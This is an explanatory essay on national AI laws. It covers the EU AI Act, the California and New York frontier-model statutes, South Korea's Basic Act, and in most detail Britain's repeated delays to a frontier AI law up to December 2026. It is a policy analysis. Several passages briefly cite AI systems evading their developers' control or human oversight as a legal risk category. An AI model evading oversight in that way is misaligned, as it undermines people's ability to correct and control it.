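# National AI laws: when to pass them, what to put in them, and how they affect developers who put safety first

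## What counts as an AI law, and who counts as a safety-focused developer

AI-specific legislation is law written for artificial intelligence systems or the companies that develop them. General laws, such as those on data protection or product liability, also apply to AI but were not written for it. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, and California and New York have both passed statutes for developers of the most capable models. Britain has put off an AI law several times, and the United States has none at the federal level. Governments disagree about when to legislate, how much to demand, and whether a law would hold back the more careful companies or protect them from less careful rivals.

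### Frontier models and the companies that build them

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Capability is awkward to define in a statute, so legislators have used the amount of computation in training instead. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 bill that rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that California uses the same figure. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to reach it.

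A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. New York applies its heavier duties only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

There are few of these companies because the resources they need are expensive and scarce. At a parliamentary hearing, the chair of Britain's Business and Trade Committee listed those resources as computing power, data, talent and investment, and named the United States and China as the two dominant players. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the committee's successor, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction. A government in that position can set conditions for selling a model on its territory,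 but it has much less say over how a company trains one.

### What safety work costs

The New York statute is a useful guide to what safety work involves, because it lists what a large developer must write down. The developer has to describe how it tests for "catastrophic risk", which the statute ties to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also result from one of a few things, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The developer must also explain what it does when a test reveals a problem, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally before release.

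All of this takes specialist staff, as well as computing power that could have gone into the next model. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release also takes time, and a bad result delays the release further. Safeguards can also make the product worse, for instance when a filter meant to stop weapons questions blocks a legitimate question from a chemist.

A developer's safety cost is roughly its spending on staff, computing power and security, the sales it loses while it delays release, and any performance lost to safeguards. A company can budget for the spending, but the lost sales are harder to plan for because they depend on other companies. If no rival is close, a six-week delay mostly postpones income by six weeks. If a rival releases a comparable model in the second week, some customers will leave and may not come back.

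### Three ways to govern a developer

States have three main ways to influence such a company, and most use some mixture.

General law applies to AI too. A person injured by a faulty product can sue its maker whether or not it contains AI, and a data protection authority can pursue a chatbot's operator as it would any other business. A government can also extend a general statute to cover a new danger, as Britain is considering with its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers will explore strengthening the bill and the regime around it to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI, including systems that evade human oversight. They will also look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. The weakness of this approach is that rules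 for essential services fall most naturally on the hospital that runs a system rather than the company that trained it, which may be in San Francisco.

Voluntary commitments are public promises that no court or regulator can enforce as such. In Britain, for example, developers voluntarily give the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, access to their models before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable and wanted it protected, but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

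AI-specific laws can make developers' safety promises legally binding, as New York's does. Most large developers already publish a safety framework, a document saying which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The New York State Senate acknowledged this in the bill's findings, but complained that not every developer gives consistent or sufficient information. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it, though they still choose most of what it promises. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

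New York does not require independent verification, a check of the developer's safety claims by someone the developer does not control. The company must describe how it uses outside evaluators and report how far they took part in assessing each new model. As the text reads, a company could report that they took no part and still comply. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the model for New York's law, takes a similar approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check the results.

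An AI-specific law need not be a frontier law, though people often confuse the two. The EU's Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, for example in hiring or policing, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Members of South Korea's National Assembly introduced nine amendments to the Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models. Its sponsors argued that the existing Act has only general provisions on "high-impact" AI and lacks an adequate safety regime for the most dangerous models.

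### Recognising a safety-focused developer

A developer counts as safety-focused here if it gives up something significant, such as time, sales, staff or computing power, to reduce risk beyond what the law requires. This test is more useful than how a company describes itself, because a developer that cares little about risk can copy a rival's statement of principles in an afternoon but will not willingly accept a two-month delay.

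Because the definition of a safety-focused developer includes the words "beyond what the law requires", fewer companies will qualify as the law requires more, even if every one of them behaves exactly as before or better. For example, publishing a safety framework went beyond the law in California until SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers there must now publish one, and New York is about to introduce a similar requirement. A fall in the number of safety-focused developers is therefore not evidence that a law has failed.

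Three kinds of company make the test harder to apply.

A developer that publishes a safety framework but has never delayed a release needs further evidence to qualify as safety-focused. The framework doesn't count, because publishing one is either easy or required by law. The company may have avoided delays by starting tests early and committing enough staff and computing power to finish in time. Or it may have set its danger thresholds so high that no test could have stopped a release. An outsider would want to know how close the results came to the thresholds, and whether the company ever changed a model because of them. New York will require summaries of each model's risk assessments, which should help a little.

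A developer that delays a release once and then advertises the delay can still count as safety-focused, because motive is not part of the test. If engineers spent those weeks fixing a fault that would have helped someone attack a power grid, the risk fell, however the company publicised the delay afterwards. It is harder to tell whether the delay cost the company anything. Good publicity may have made up for the lost sales, or the model may have been late anyway because the chips were late. Most of the doubt would be settled by a record of the work done during the delay and by how the company behaves next time, with a rival about to release and no journalists watching. One costly delay is a reason to call the company safety-focused for that release, but it is weak evidence for applying the label permanently.

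Whether a company that warns the public about the dangers of AI while racing to build it counts as safety-focused depends on how it gets its speed. Critics call such a company hypocritical, and its defenders reply that somebody will build these systems regardless, so it had better be somebody who worries. That dispute does not decide the case, because the test concerns what a company does rather than what it says. A developer with more chips or better researchers can move fast and still spend heavily on testing, but one that is fast because it shortened its testing does not qualify, whatever warnings it gives. Many companies will probably do some of each, which suggests treating safety focus as a matter of degree and asking about particular decisions.

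### Light rules and races

A light regulatory stance is a government's choice to rely on existing law, guidance and voluntary promises instead of binding AI-specific duties. The term often appears alongside "innovation race", a contest in which being first is worth so much that each developer gains by cutting safety work to save time. In everyday use, "AI race" usually means only that companies or countries are competing hard, whether or not developers gain by cutting safety work.

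Britain comes close to having the light stance without a race of its own. It has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and most of the leading companies are elsewhere. Google DeepMind, in London, is a large exception, though its parent company is American. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reports on a BBC interview of 6 December 2026 with the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. Reynolds said that much of the race is between the United States and China, and that a country with regulations but no developers is no better off than one with developers but no regulations. Whether or not that is a good reason not to legislate, he is right to treat rules and developers as separate things.

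Developers can also keep racing under a binding law. If a developer expects to earn an extra billion dollars by releasing first, and skipping a month of tests would let it do so, the threat of a $3 million fine barely reduces its incentive to skip them. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed fiercely under California's law since January 2026. The law's existence does not establish whether that competition pushes either company to cut its safety work.

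### Where eight jurisdictions stand

"In force" is ambiguous for most of these laws because they have a commencement lag, the time between the passing of a law and the day its duties apply. The EU's lag is long and varies by duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, dates the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 and the fines from a year later. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under the deal summarised in White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026), the main duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside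 regulated products.

South Korea's Act applies, but the government is withholding fines during a guidance period that ends in January 2027. The country's main employers' federation says the detailed standards are unfinished and wants more time (김, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*, 2026). In New York, large developers can already register, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) gives a January start for California's law and lists an Illinois statute due to begin in 2027.

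The entries for China and Japan below cover rules from 2023 and 2025, and either country may have added to or changed its rules since.

| Jurisdiction | Position | As of |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute; the business secretary opposes one | December 2026 (Constantin) |
| European Union | AI Act: model rules enforceable, high-risk duties due in 2027 and 2028 | October 2026 (European Parliament) |
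| United States (federal) | No frontier AI statute; policy still under debate | November 2026 (Ziosi) |
| California | SB 53 in force since January 2026 | November 2026 (Chip Dispatch) |
| New York | RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open | November 2026 (EconoTimes) |
| China | Binding administrative rules for public generative AI services | August 2023 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act in force; fines on hold until January 2027 | December 2026 (김) |
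| Japan | Act to promote AI, without fines for developers | September 2025 |

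## Finding out why a government is waiting: Britain from 2023 to 2026

Britain's governing party promised a law for frontier developers in its 2024 manifesto, but in December 2026 there is still no bill. Ministers have given several explanations for the wait, and an adviser needs to know which is the real one because each calls for a different response. For example, a good study may persuade a minister who lacks evidence, but it won't persuade one who is afraid of annoying Washington.

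### Six kinds of reason

Anyone assessing a government's stated reason for waiting can ask what records would exist if the reason were true, and what event would remove it. Ministers should name that event in advance, because once it has happened it is easy to find something else to wait for.

| Reason for delay | Evidence that would reveal it | Event that should end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Studies with deadlines, and a list of what ministers want to find out | The studies report |
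| Fear of losing investment | Warnings from particular investors about particular projects | The money arrives, or similar laws elsewhere leave investment steady |
| Alignment with an ally | Postponements that follow the ally's elections or trade talks | The ally settles its own policy |
| Bundling with another dispute | One bill or one timetable for both subjects | The other dispute ends, or ministers split the bill |
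| Loss of institutional capacity | Empty posts, no drafting team, no responsible minister | A department takes over the work with staff and money |
| Lobbying | Drafts that change after a company objects | None that ministers would announce |

A government waiting to align with an ally may want to see the ally's rules so that it can write compatible ones, and that wait ends when the ally acts. Or it may want to avoid a quarrel, and that wait can last as long as the ally might object. Officials will be reading drafts and meeting their counterparts if they want compatible rules, but mostly watching the trade talks if they want to avoid a quarrel.

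If a government is waiting because it fears losing investment, it matters whether the law would bind the companies that would leave. At a July 2026 hearing of the Business and Trade Committee, published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited Britain's "AI growth zones" with more than £28 billion of private investment. The zones speed up planning and permits for data centres, which a law on frontier models would not regulate. But the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, pointed out that many of the beneficiaries are American companies. A company could threaten to cancel a data centre to stop a law about models. If ministers have received such a threat, they should be able to name the project and the sum of money involved.

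Delay sometimes causes a loss of capacity rather than resulting from it, since a government that has lost interest in a bill will give its staff other work. The order of events helps to show which caused the other.

Lobbying is the hardest explanation to establish because no minister offers it as a reason, and a meeting with a company is weak evidence of it. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind in late November and pressed both on the risks. Those conversations could have led to a weaker policy or a stronger one. It would be better evidence if ministers had dropped a duty from the draft bill soon after a company complained about it, but outsiders cannot check this because Labour never published a draft.

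### 2023 to 2025: a white paper, a promise and two postponements

In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government proposed having existing regulators oversee AI within their own sectors instead of creating a new AI regulator. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *AI regulation in the UK*, calls this a sectoral approach. A medicines regulator would deal with AI in medicine, for example, and a financial regulator with AI in banking. This works well enough for a tool with one use, but a frontier model has so many uses that every regulator is responsible for some of them and nobody is responsible for the model itself.

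When the government responded to its consultation in February 2024, ministers accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once understanding of the risks had matured. Their stated reason for waiting was that they didn't yet know enough, and some of what the government did supports this. In 2023 it had founded what is now the AI Security Institute, and its spending on a laboratory full of scientists suggests that it did want to understand the risks.

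The government neglected the much easier task of analysing the gaps in AI regulation, though. A Commons committee had asked for that analysis in 2023, so by 2026 the government had had three years to do it. In February 2026, at a hearing published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether anyone had completed it. He said he had not seen any single study. His department had looked at online safety, found that some chatbots might fall outside the law, and asked Parliament for powers to deal with them. He could not say whether regulators had looked for gaps in other departments' subjects.

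Labour had meanwhile come to power with a more definite policy. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, quotes its 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms and named no bill. The Guardian later reported that ministers had planned a short bill requiring developers to give the institute their models for testing. A Labour business secretary rejected nearly the same requirement in December 2026.

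Ministers first postponed the bill in February 2025. The Guardian reported that they had delayed it until at least the summer to align with the new Trump administration, and that they also worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Nobody seems to have decided that the risks were smaller than Labour had thought. That month Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. The timing fits the alignment explanation well, since President Trump had revoked the previous administration's main AI order on taking office in January. But it doesn't show whether Britain was waiting for American rules or avoiding an argument about them.

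The Guardian also reported that Kyle decided in June 2025 to replace the short bill with a larger one that would also cover copyright, delaying legislation by at least another year. The government had proposed letting developers train models on books, music and pictures without permission unless the owners reserved their rights. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes strong opposition from the creative industries and several attempts to force new protections into law. Those attempts failed, but ministers accepted a statutory timetable as a compromise, with a substantive update due by 18 March 2026.

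Copyright has very little to do with testing a model for dangerous capabilities, because whether a model can help someone make a weapon does not depend on who owned the text it learned from. But there was a decent tactical case for covering both in one bill. Members of the House of Lords had just spent weeks trying to add copyright clauses to a bill about data, and they would surely have tried the same with a short AI bill, which might then have grown.

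The government dropped its AI bill while the copyright process that was supposed to be delaying it was still running. If copyright was the obstacle, the time to reconsider the bill was March 2026. But on 3 December 2025 the new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told lawmakers that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the session starting in mid-2026 (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). The government preferred narrower measures, such as protecting children online. Twelve days later Kendall laid before Parliament the progress report on copyright that the timetable required (UK Parliament, 2025, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update*).

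### 2026: an ally moves and a department disappears

In January 2026 ministers asked 19 regulators how they would enable safe AI-powered innovation. The template letter in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026) opens with economic growth and asks for regulation that supports investment. This is fair evidence that investment mattered to the government, but weaker evidence about a frontier law, because the letter went to regulators of sectors that use AI. In June the government told the House of Lords that "most" AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, which leaves room for an exception for frontier models (parliamentary record, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026).

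The United States acted in the same week. In a Lords debate on 4 June, republished by Parallel Parliament, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander said the Trump administration had just issued an order "compelling" new frontier models to be submitted for review. "Compelling" was her word, and an executive order is easier to reverse than a statute, but the law firm TLT (2026) also describes a new White House oversight framework that gives the American government early access to models. If Britain had been waiting to see what its ally would do, it now had an American policy to work from. No British bill followed, which suggests that "alignment" had mostly meant avoiding a quarrel with the United States, or that Britain's reason for waiting had changed by then.

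A month later Narayan gave the Business and Trade Committee a different account. He said that Britain already saw the leading models before release because of "capability, not statute", and that any change of method had to be judged by whether it would improve on that result. He did not rule out a statute, which was a slight shift from February, when he had told the human rights committee that he saw no reason to change the design of the AI Security Institute.

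Burnham became prime minister that summer, and the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By September Narayan was working from the Cabinet Office. The Guardian reported on 18 September that ministers had begun work on a pre-release testing law, but that the work had lapsed before the department closed. The closure therefore cannot by itself explain why the work stopped. Officials may have seen the closure coming, or the bill may already have lost support among ministers.

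The government's messages that autumn were hard to reconcile. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that on 8 September the government declined to back a private member's bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but remained open to narrower measures on national security. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that ministers were still considering the full range of interventions. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he then argued at Labour's annual conference that there was hardly anything left to legislate for, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

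John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim from the owners, and a developer that buys licences can train lawfully. A bigger problem with the argument is that it concerns models built in Britain, while the models that worry people in Britain come from abroad. A law that covers only British training would not affect them. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

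On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", and added that no single country could deal with these challenges alone. He compared the moment with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He meant that expertise matters more than passing laws, but it was a law, the Factory Act of 1833, that created those inspectors and gave them the right to enter mills. The AI Security Institute has no comparable right and depends largely on developers agreeing to give it access.

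Burnham used stronger language on 30 November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the government suspected AI had enabled. The prime minister warned of systems that could improve themselves without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. One of the compact's four guardrails would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. At home, the Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. It named only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The next day, Khan (2026) complained in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that principles are not laws.

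### The refusal of 6 December

Six days after Burnham's statement, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Put together from Constantin and from Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the argument runs like this:

1. The companies that develop frontier models are mostly in the United States and China.
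2. If Britain imposed a legal duty on them, it could lose access to their models.
3. A law would therefore be counterproductive.

Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The second point is true of any law, so it is not a reason to reject this one. The argument about access is more serious.

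### Are the developers out of reach?

Broadly speaking, the developers are abroad. In July Narayan said that none of the three companies whose closed models Britain tests, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, was in the country "from an incorporation or training point of view". But in February he had told the human rights committee that many of the teams behind Google's Gemini models sit in King's Cross, London. Both statements may be right if the parent company and the computers used for training are elsewhere, but employees in King's Cross are well within reach of a British court.

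Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as countries routinely do for imported goods. A British regulator needs permission to inspect a car factory in Japan, but Britain can still bar the factory's cars from sale if they don't meet British standards. The same method could work for a model sold by subscription, because the developer would like to keep its British revenue.

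It works much less well for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without dealing with the developer again. Narayan told the committee in July that very capable open models were spreading from China, and that Britain had no statutory power over them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that such models are hard to control after release. Reynolds treats the two countries alike, but the argument is good only for some Chinese developers and is poor for OpenAI.

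The government's own conduct also counts against the claim that foreign developers are out of reach, and suggests that the government itself does not really believe it. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), ministers tabled a clause for the cyber bill in October that would let them regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention such a power when it summarised the bill six weeks later, so it would be unwise to rely on the clause until its wording is final. There are also older examples. Narayan told the human rights committee that model developers face a distinct criminal liability if their systems can create child sexual abuse material. In his October speech he took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images without consent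 and for standing up to "the richest man in the world", apparently Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok.

### Would a legal duty cost Britain the models?

A developer might decide that the British market is not worth the trouble, or launch in Britain later than elsewhere. The American government might also restrict British access, either to protect its companies or for reasons unrelated to British law.

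Something of that last kind happened in June 2026, when an American export directive forced Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 off the market within three days of its release, according to the law firm DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty*. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, adds that the directive covered only foreign users. Anthropic could not cleanly separate them from Americans, so it withdrew the model everywhere until the restriction ended. The Cabinet Office then ordered an urgent review of how losing access to a frontier model would affect Britain.

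This episode supports both sides of the argument. It shows that Britain can lose access to a model overnight, so Reynolds's worry had a basis. But Britain lost access even though it had passed no law, and the decision came from the White House rather than from an offended company. If ministers fear American retaliation, they should say so and explain why a testing duty would provoke it when Washington is reviewing models itself.

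A developer deciding whether to leave Britain would weigh its British revenue against the burden of complying with the law. Labour's original bill would have required developers to give the institute models for testing, which the largest American developers already do voluntarily. If they continue, a legal duty would add the legal risk of a mistake, some paperwork and perhaps a precedent that other countries will copy. Those burdens are real, but it would be odd to abandon a rich market of nearly 70 million people over them. A law that went well beyond current practice, such as one that allowed a release to be blocked for months, would give developers a stronger reason to leave.

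The European Union is the closest thing to a trial. Its AI Act covers foreign companies that sell into the bloc, including British ones, as the consultancy College Green Group points out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but Meta refused. Meta had also announced in July 2024 that it would withhold a version of its Llama model from the EU because of what it called unpredictable regulation, so European rules have kept some products from Europeans.

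An older case comes from Italy, which is closer to Britain in size. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. This was the kind of loss of access Reynolds fears, but OpenAI complied and restored the service about four weeks later, with clearer privacy information and an age check. The authority was applying general law to a much younger product, and a month without access might do more harm now that companies build their work around these models.

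None of this settles what a British testing duty would do, because the EU has about 450 million people and more bargaining power than Britain, and the Commission has been able to enforce its rules on models only since August 2026. It would help to compare the number of days between each frontier model's American and European launches before and after that date. If the gap does not grow over a year or so, the fear that a binding law drives models away will look much weaker. If it does grow, Britain should expect to wait at least as long for new models.

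### The AI Security Institute's early access

The institute has access to models that nobody can buy yet. Constantin relays a Guardian report that officials fear the institute could lose this early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. This is a better argument than the one about customers' access to finished products, because the institute's access depends on goodwill, and Narayan himself called it "very tenuous".

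A law could make developers less candid. A developer may be willing to show an unfinished model to scientists who will help fix it, but hesitate to show it to an authority that could use the results to impose a fine. Companies can appear to cooperate fully while sending a model late or withholding a version that might cause them trouble. Narayan told the July hearing that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to evaluate closed models from all three leading companies before deployment, and that to his knowledge no country outside the United States had obtained such access through a statute. If he is right, Britain has more to lose from a badly designed law than countries without access.

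However, his comparison, made on 8 July, was soon out of date, because the Commission's power to evaluate models began on 2 August. It is not yet clear whether the Commission will use that power before a model is released or only afterwards.

Outsiders also have difficulty finding out how good the institute's existing access to models is, which weakens the argument for protecting it. In January Narayan was asked which companies had given the institute their newest models before release, and answered that the government does not give a running commentary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard complained that the institute had worked on some models in a shortened period, and Narayan disputed that it had been unable to evaluate them.

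The US government may now also have a say in who sees American models early. When the Cabinet Office announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, it said this followed work with the developers "and the US Government". If Washington does have a say, Britain depends on it as well as on the companies' goodwill, and a British law affects only the companies.

Parliament could test the fear fairly easily by having a committee call the three companies and ask each whether it would give the institute less access if a statute required the present level. Some would no doubt hedge, but a company that answered yes in public would be admitting that its cooperation depends on Britain having no power to insist on it. Ministers would then know how far they can rely on their voluntary arrangement. Lawmakers could also ease some of the worry about candour by keeping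 the institute's scientists separate from whoever imposes the fines.

### Would the loss outweigh the benefit?

A law that put access at risk could still do more good than harm. On this argument, the law does more harm than good only if *p × L* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the extra probability of losing access because of the law, *L* is the harm from losing access, and *B* is the harm that the law would prevent.

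Suppose that losing new models for a month would cost Britain £2 billion, and that a testing duty raised the annual chance of this by five percentage points. The duty's expected cost would be £100 million a year. These figures are invented, but ministers would need real estimates of both the loss and the added risk. The Cabinet Office's review is about the loss. Its economic half covers what firms lose if they go without a new model for a few weeks while competitors elsewhere use it. Its security half covers whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone repairs them.

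The security half could make *L* very large. The Cabinet Office says that pilots using frontier AI have already helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. A country is in a bad position if its attackers have the newest model and its defenders do not. But the same hacking abilities are also one reason to test models before release, so they raise *B* too. The review cannot supply *p*, the number that Reynolds's argument depends on most.

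The conclusion is also broader than the argument supports. Reynolds was arguing against compulsory independent testing before release. It is much harder to show that a developer would leave Britain because it had to report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers, particularly when California already requires developers to report serious incidents and New York will do so from January 2027. A minister can reject compulsory testing to protect access and still legislate for other duties.

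His claim that no single country could pass such a law is literally wrong, since Parliament can pass any law it chooses. He presumably meant that a law passed alone would not work. Byrne answers that several countries could act together, and the committee he chairs has asked for evidence on a global convention in 2027. A developer that would withdraw from Britain might not withdraw from Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU at once, so a joint law would lower *p*. Burnham's compact could also lead countries to legislate together. If the G20 agreed that independent experts should be able to check developers' safety work, those experts would need a right of entry, which in Britain would normally require a statute. The government has promised to seek the agreement but has not committed to passing a statute.

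### Different reasons, same outcome

Some of the reasons for waiting should have lapsed once a particular event happened, and those events have now happened. Washington began reviewing frontier models in June 2026. The deadline for the copyright update passed in March. The government may have lost some capacity with the technology department, but by the end of November it had an AI minister in the cabinet, a committee chaired by the prime minister and new money for testing. None of this produced a bill, so none of those reasons alone was holding the law back.

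The changing reasons do not prove that ministers were lying. Britain had three prime ministers between the white paper and Reynolds's interview, and a new minister can legitimately have different reasons. Circumstances also changed. Losing access to a frontier model was a much more concrete worry after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 than it had been in early 2025. The changing reasons do not prove lobbying either, which would need separate evidence. They also do not show that the delay was a mistake, since a government can make a sensible decision for poor reasons.

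The government's reasons may also have changed less than the list suggests. In late 2025, in a Lords exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that the priority was to secure British access to the best models. The wish to align with Washington, the defence of "capability, not statute" and Reynolds's refusal could all come from the same concern, that Britain depends on a few American companies and on an American government that can cut off access to their models. The copyright arguments do not fit this explanation, and may have been little more than convenient. If dependence is the lasting reason, another report on the dangers of AI is unlikely to change the policy, but evidence that Britain would keep its access after passing a law might.

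An adviser could therefore ask Reynolds to say now which event would be enough for the government to legislate. It might be a G20 agreement, a year of European enforcement in which developers still release models there on time, or a public commitment from developers to keep working with the institute under a statute. If he accepts none of these, it would be more accurate to describe the government as opposed to the law than as waiting, and people can then debate whether that opposition is right.

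## Explaining why laws take the form they do: Europe, the United States and Asia

The pressures that kept Britain from passing an AI law also shaped the AI laws that other places passed. Anyone thinking of copying a foreign AI law needs to know which features legislators chose because they expected them to work, and which they accepted to get enough votes.

### Why the EU began with uses

The European Commission modelled its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act on product-safety law. Under EU rules, the maker of a lift or a toy states what the product is for, checks it against the legal requirements and puts a CE mark on it before selling it. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains how the Commission adapted this method by sorting AI uses into four levels of risk, from banned practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, to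 uses with no new duties. Most of the duties applied to "high-risk" uses such as law enforcement, where a provider would have to test the system and arrange for human oversight before putting it on the market.

The Commission had practical reasons for this choice. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Commission relied mainly on the power to improve the single market, which the EU has long used for product rules. The Commission also had a 2008 decision on product safety to work from. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the draft's wording to that decision.

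This approach suits software with one job. A company that sells a program for ranking job applications knows what its customers will do with it, but the developer of a large language model does not. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that a vendor could try to avoid the ban on manipulative systems by selling a general-purpose system and leaving the customer to configure it. Madiega records a complaint from an industry group, the European Enterprises Alliance, that responsibilities were unclear when a customer put a general-purpose model to a high-risk use.

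### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The later change is usually attributed to ChatGPT, but the dates support this only in part. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), ChatGPT's release in November 2022 caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant adjustments. Yet the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted a position that already had provisions on general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, which was too soon for 27 governments to have drafted and agreed them in response. ChatGPT better explains the Parliament's position of June 2023, which had layered rules for general-purpose systems, including generative models of the kind behind ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's history of the law, *Artificial intelligence act*.

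Germany, France and Italy then tried to remove the binding rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reports that the three governments suddenly reversed their position at a meeting on 9 November 2023, under pressure from national AI companies. The German developer Aleph Alpha and the French developer Mistral feared excessive regulation. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story, describes a joint paper in which the three governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

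They could make this threat because the Council's voting rules let four or more countries block a law if together they have more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more country.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. All providers of general-purpose models would have some duties, with exceptions for free and open-source models. Providers of models with "high-impact capabilities" would have more. The Act therefore has separate rules for uses and for models largely because of timing and bargaining. A country that starts now and cares mostly about frontier models has little reason to put its rules inside a product-safety law.

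### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The Commission proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters (2026). The Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the original duties would have started.

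| Duties | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
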